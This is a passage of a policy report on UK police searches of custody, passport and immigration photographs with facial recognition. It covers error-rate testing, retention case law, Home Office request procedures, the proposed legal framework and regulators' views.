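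Nobody knows for certain how many people police have wrongly arrested after a search. After the laboratory's findings came out, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. Poor records make the lack of known cases less reassuring. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found police do not always log face searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. In separate audits, the data protection regulator found that forces complied with its rules less well for retrospective searches than for live cameras, and called for better training, record keeping and accuracy checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

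### The measurements that would settle it

The quickest step would be for the NPCC to publish the threshold it uses now and the one it plans to use with IDEMIA's algorithm. Outsiders could then look up the laboratory's error rates at those thresholds.

The Home Office could also repeat the laboratory's test on the full custody collection, using CCTV stills of volunteers who have never been arrested. To show that the FPIR for Black women is probably below 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 different Black women, fifty times as many as took part in 2025, and get no false results. If there were a few false results, it would need to test more women.

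Testing the human checks is harder, but police could do it by adding searches with known answers to operators' ordinary work without telling them which searches were tests. The share of wrong candidates that operators passed to an investigator, broken down by ethnicity and sex, would show how much of the software's bias the operators remove. HMICFRS or the Forensic Science Regulator, which supported the inspection, could run such a test without waiting for the new law.

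Finally, forces would have to record the outcome of every search: whether an operator reported a match, what other evidence the investigator found, whether police arrested anyone, and whether that person turned out to be innocent. The most important figure in this dispute is the number of wrongful arrests per 100,000 searches for each ethnic group. Forces could start collecting this data for PND searches now, which would give them a baseline for judging whether the new matcher is safer.

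## Which images police may search and who supervises them

Police can search custody images themselves. To search passport or immigration photographs, they have to ask the Home Office, whose staff run the search and decide what to send back. Police currently have no technical means of searching those photographs directly, but the shared matcher platform could provide one.

| Collection | Infrastructure | What police can do now | What ministers have raised |
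|---|---|---|---|
| Custody images | On the PND, moving to the new matcher | Search directly | A new law on police face searches |
| Passport photographs | Due to move to the shared platform | Ask the Home Office to search | Direct searches under conditions |
| Immigration photographs | Due to move to the shared platform | Ask the Home Office to search | Direct searches under conditions |
| Digital identity photographs | Not among the collections in IBM's migration stages | Outside the Home Office's search guidance | Not mentioned in the 2025 consultation |

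### Custody images of people never convicted

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets police photograph anyone they detain after an arrest, with or without consent, and sets no deadline for deleting the photograph. However, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 normally requires police to destroy DNA and fingerprints if no conviction follows, with exceptions for some serious offences.

In 2012, the High Court ruled on the custody photographs of two people who never went to trial, a woman arrested on suspicion of assault and a 12-year-old boy arrested on suspicion of rape. The Metropolitan Police had kept the photographs under a policy that allowed it to do so for at least six years and possibly far longer. The court held that this breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because the policy treated innocent people much like convicted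 ones. It gave the force months to write a new policy.

In 2017 the Home Office introduced a right to ask police to delete an image. Someone without a conviction can apply to the force, which should agree unless it has an exceptional policing reason to refuse. People who do not know about the scheme, or do not want to contact the police again, stay in the database.

Ministers defended this arrangement mainly on cost. Forces kept photographs on local systems with no link to the national record of convictions, so staff would have had to find and delete them by hand. That explains why the images are still there, but it does not answer the court's objection to police keeping them at all. Officials have also argued that a photograph is less intrusive than DNA or fingerprints, but face search weakens that argument because police can now search a photograph much as they search a fingerprint. The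 European Court of Human Rights took face recognition into account in 2020, when it held that police in Northern Ireland could not keep a convicted drink-driver's photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile indefinitely.

The move to the Strategic Facial Matcher is a good opportunity to clear the backlog of custody images of people whose cases ended without a conviction. The new algorithm has to re-encode every custody image it will search, so the Home Office could leave these out. It would first have to link photographs to case outcomes, which is the expensive part.

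### How police get a passport or immigration search

In October 2023 Chris Philp, then the Conservative policing minister, told a meeting at his party's conference that police should search passport photographs as well as custody images, including to catch shoplifters. About 45 million people hold British passports. Philp wanted forces to start searching the databases separately straight away, and hoped that within two years a new platform would let them search them all at once.

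Police were already searching the passport collection. Searches rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023, according to figures that Big Brother Watch and another campaign group, Privacy International, obtained under freedom of information law and published in August 2025. Searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. Police searched the PND far more often, about 330 times for every passport search in 2023. The campaigners' main objection was that the Home Office had allowed the passport and immigration searches without telling the public or Parliament.

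The Home Office (2025) first published its rules for police requests on 15 September, the month after those figures came out. The current version, the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*, dates from April 2026. It sets out this procedure:

1. The force tries every other reasonable way to identify the person, including local and national police databases. If the person is foreign and the force has their fingerprints, it must search the immigration fingerprints first.
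2. A senior enough officer, normally an inspector, approves the request.
3. The force sends a form to the Passport Office if it thinks the person is British, to UK Visas and Immigration if it thinks they are foreign, or to both if it does not know.
4. Specially trained Home Office staff decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate. Its purpose must be to deal with serious crime, protect national security or prevent a serious risk to life.
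5. Staff run the search, and at least two of them must confirm a match by eye before they release it.
6. The force receives the matching photograph with details such as the person's name, date of birth and passport number, and sometimes their last known address.
7. The Home Office keeps a record for up to six years of who asked, when, whether it authorised the search and what the search found.

"Serious crime" includes any sexual offence. Other offences must normally carry a possible prison sentence of two years or more and involve violence, grooming, online criminality or the prospect of substantial financial gain. This definition would exclude most of the shoplifting Philp had in mind but include an assault that causes actual bodily harm. It is looser than the campaign groups' joint proposal for custody images, which would require police to expect a sentence of at least four years.

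One check on police is tighter here than on the PND, because two people outside the force must agree on a match before the investigator sees anyone's face. But the process is weak on independence, since an inspector approves a colleague's request and the decision then passes to the department that wants police to use more facial recognition. If the department's staff refuse, the force can ask the staff's team leader to review the decision. Nobody represents passport holders at any stage, although the guidance acknowledges that a search could affect the privacy of everyone in the collection.

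### The August 2026 guidance for Home Office teams

On 28 August 2026 the Home Office (2026) issued new guidance on search requests from its own teams. Police forces cannot use it to request searches and remain under the April rules.

Officers in Immigration Enforcement, Border Force and Border Security Command, and the Passport Office's counter-fraud officers, may also request a search. They must first have tried other reasonable ways to identify the person, and they normally need approval from a manager of Senior Officer or Senior Executive Officer grade. They and the staff who run the search must keep the same records as for police requests, again for up to six years.

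The permitted grounds for a search are unclear because two parts of the guidance conflict. One limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, in the same words as the police rules. The other adds border security, customs, immigration and nationality work, any criminal offence, identifying people who are dead, ill or injured, and checking whether someone has obtained something they are not legally entitled to. The narrow wording is probably left over from the police version, since a limit to serious crime would rule out much routine immigration work.

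The checks on matches are also looser. Passport and immigration staff send back possible matches, which the requesting officer and at least one colleague must compare with the original picture. Some teams can search immigration photographs directly through a system called IABSWeb, which rates each possible match as high, medium or low. They must record each search and confirm any match with another officer. Only Passport Office staff can search passport photographs directly.

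These rules could matter to police because Home Office officers often work alongside them. An immigration officer on a joint operation may search on grounds that a detective could not use. The Home Office allows its officers to share results with police only if the purpose of the request was serious crime, national security or preventing a serious risk to life. This stops police from avoiding their own rules by having immigration officers search for them, provided that officers record the true purpose and someone checks.

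### The present legal basis

No single Act of Parliament governs police face searches. Police rely on their common law powers to prevent and detect crime, and must comply with the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010. The Equality Act requires them to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

Passport photographs have even less basis in statute. The Passport Office holds and searches them under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers can exercise without an Act of Parliament. It keeps them for 80 years. Immigration photographs have a stronger statutory basis, because the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 and later regulations let officials share them with police.

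The best argument available to critics comes from a case about live cameras. Article 8 allows the state to interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", so the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials will act, and must limit officials' discretion. In 2019 the High Court accepted that common law powers were enough for South Wales Police to use live facial recognition. But in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had used it unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

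The April guidance is more precise than those policies because it defines serious crime, sets a procedure and is public, but it gives people little lasting protection. The Home Secretary adopted it without a vote in Parliament and can change it in the same way. One small change of this kind has, since April 2026, allowed immigration staff to give police the names, dates of birth and sex markers of people they match. A later minister could also add shoplifting to the definition of serious crime without a vote.

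In the consultation that Jones opened in December 2025, the Home Office called the legal basis a "patchwork" and acknowledged that the rules on facial images leave more discretion than those on DNA and fingerprints and lack the same statutory oversight.

### What ministers asked about other databases

Police can already search immigration fingerprints directly. In the consultation, the Home Office raised the possibility of also letting them search for faces in other government databases if police records had failed to identify someone. It asked whether such searches should be allowed for serious offences, for safeguarding, such as finding a missing person, and for identifying people who are injured, unwell or dead. It also asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve each search, and which of them should be able to review the records.

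Direct access would probably increase the number of searches sharply. Forces ran about 291,000 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and roughly 76,000 of them returned no possible match. If police ran a tenth of those against the passport collection, they would search it about 7,600 times a year, 18 times as often as in 2023. At the same threshold and with pictures of similar quality, a search of 45 million passport holders would also produce more than twice as many wrong candidates as a search of 19 million custody images. Most of the people wrongly picked out would have no police record.

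Supporters can point to an ICO survey, cited by the Home Office, in which 68% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs, 67% with driving licence photographs and 72% with immigration records. These figures do not show how many would accept direct searches for minor offences or without independent approval.

Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, proposed matching the level of approval to the risk when police search databases that were not created for law enforcement. This looks workable at present volumes, although Liberty thought independent approval unfeasible for retrospective searches in general. On the latest disclosed figures, police searched the passport and immigration collections only around 500 times a year in total, so an independent official would have to decide about two requests a day. Approval would take far more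 work if police gained direct access and used it freely, so Parliament would need to settle the approval rule before police get that access.

The digital ID that the government announced in September 2025 is to include a photograph, but it is unclear whether police could search it. Neither set of Home Office search guidance covers the digital ID, and the consultation paper does not mention it. But the Home Office asked about "other government databases, such as the passport and immigration databases", and "such as" means that the list could include others. Even if ministers excluded the digital ID, many holders would still have a photograph in the passport or immigration collection.

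### What the government announced in November 2026

The Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation closing, but took almost 38. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, contains what the department calls "high-level proposals". The department plans a statute that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and an independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing ones.

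The Home Office did not mention passport, immigration or digital identity photographs in its announcement that day. The clearest limit it described was that police should use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That rule is for live cameras and makes little sense for a search of stored images, where what matters is which offence justifies the search and whose photographs it covers.

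The new watchdog will advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about emerging technologies. In extreme cases, if a force breaks the rules, the watchdog can take enforcement action that could lead a court to grant an injunction stopping the force from using the technology. An injunction could be an effective threat against a force that openly defies the rules, but it is a slow remedy for an individual improper search. The consultation also suggested lesser powers, including demanding information, issuing compliance notices and taking complaints from the public, which would probably matter more from day to day.

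The government will write a legally binding code of practice for police in consultation with the watchdog, which it plans to create through the Police Reform Bill. By mid-November, ministers had not put the bill before Parliament or given a date for it. Forces can start using the new matcher in 2027, so some may well search with it before either the watchdog or the code exists.

### What the present regulators have found

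Until then, the ICO is the outside regulator for passport and immigration searches and enforces data protection law against police forces. It can demand information and impose fines, but it depends heavily on what officials tell it. In December 2025, after the laboratory's findings of bias came out, the ICO complained that nobody had told it about the problem despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and it asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

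The audits of police forces that Infosecurity Magazine covered in August 2026 resulted in advice from the ICO. That may be enough for forces that want to improve, but if a force ignored the advice, the ICO would have to decide whether to use its stronger powers.

A second regulator could also create confusion. The ICO (2026) asked for legal duties to consult, including for the new body, and for written agreements between regulators to keep their interpretations of the rules consistent. Otherwise, a force that had improperly searched passport photographs could receive conflicting instructions from the two regulators.

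In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, Webster welcomed the plans to give the watchdog compliance powers and to extend the law to other public services. But he said the government had not settled several questions, including how it would measure necessity and proportionality and who would judge whether a technology works and is acceptable. He also wanted more detail on the watchdog's audit powers.

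His most important question about stored images was which safeguards would go in the Act and which in the code. If the Act lists the collections police may search, a minister will have to return to Parliament to add another. If the code lists them, adding one will be easier, and the new law could leave passport photographs little better protected than they are under the present guidance.

### The clauses and figures to look for

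The bill could settle most of the legal dispute by listing the only image collections police may search. For each collection, it would need to state which offences or emergencies justify a search, who approves the search, and whether police receive a list of candidates or only a match confirmed by someone else. It should also say whether adding a collection, such as digital identity photographs, requires a new Act or only a vote on regulations. Its rules on custody images should be judged by whether they require police to delete photographs of people who are not convicted, without waiting for a request.

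The Home Office could publish some of the missing figures now, because its rules require staff to give senior managers a report on the number of police requests and the responses at least once a year. A public version, broken down by force, type of offence and reason for refusal, would show whether the limit to serious crime works. If staff almost never refuse a request, either forces are choosing their cases carefully or the check is a formality. An independent auditor could find out which by reading a sample of requests.

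It would also help to know how many passport and immigration searches identified a suspect whom police could not have found in another way, since the case for direct access depends on that number. Another useful figure is how many custody images show people with no conviction, which the Home Office could count when it moves the images to the new system.
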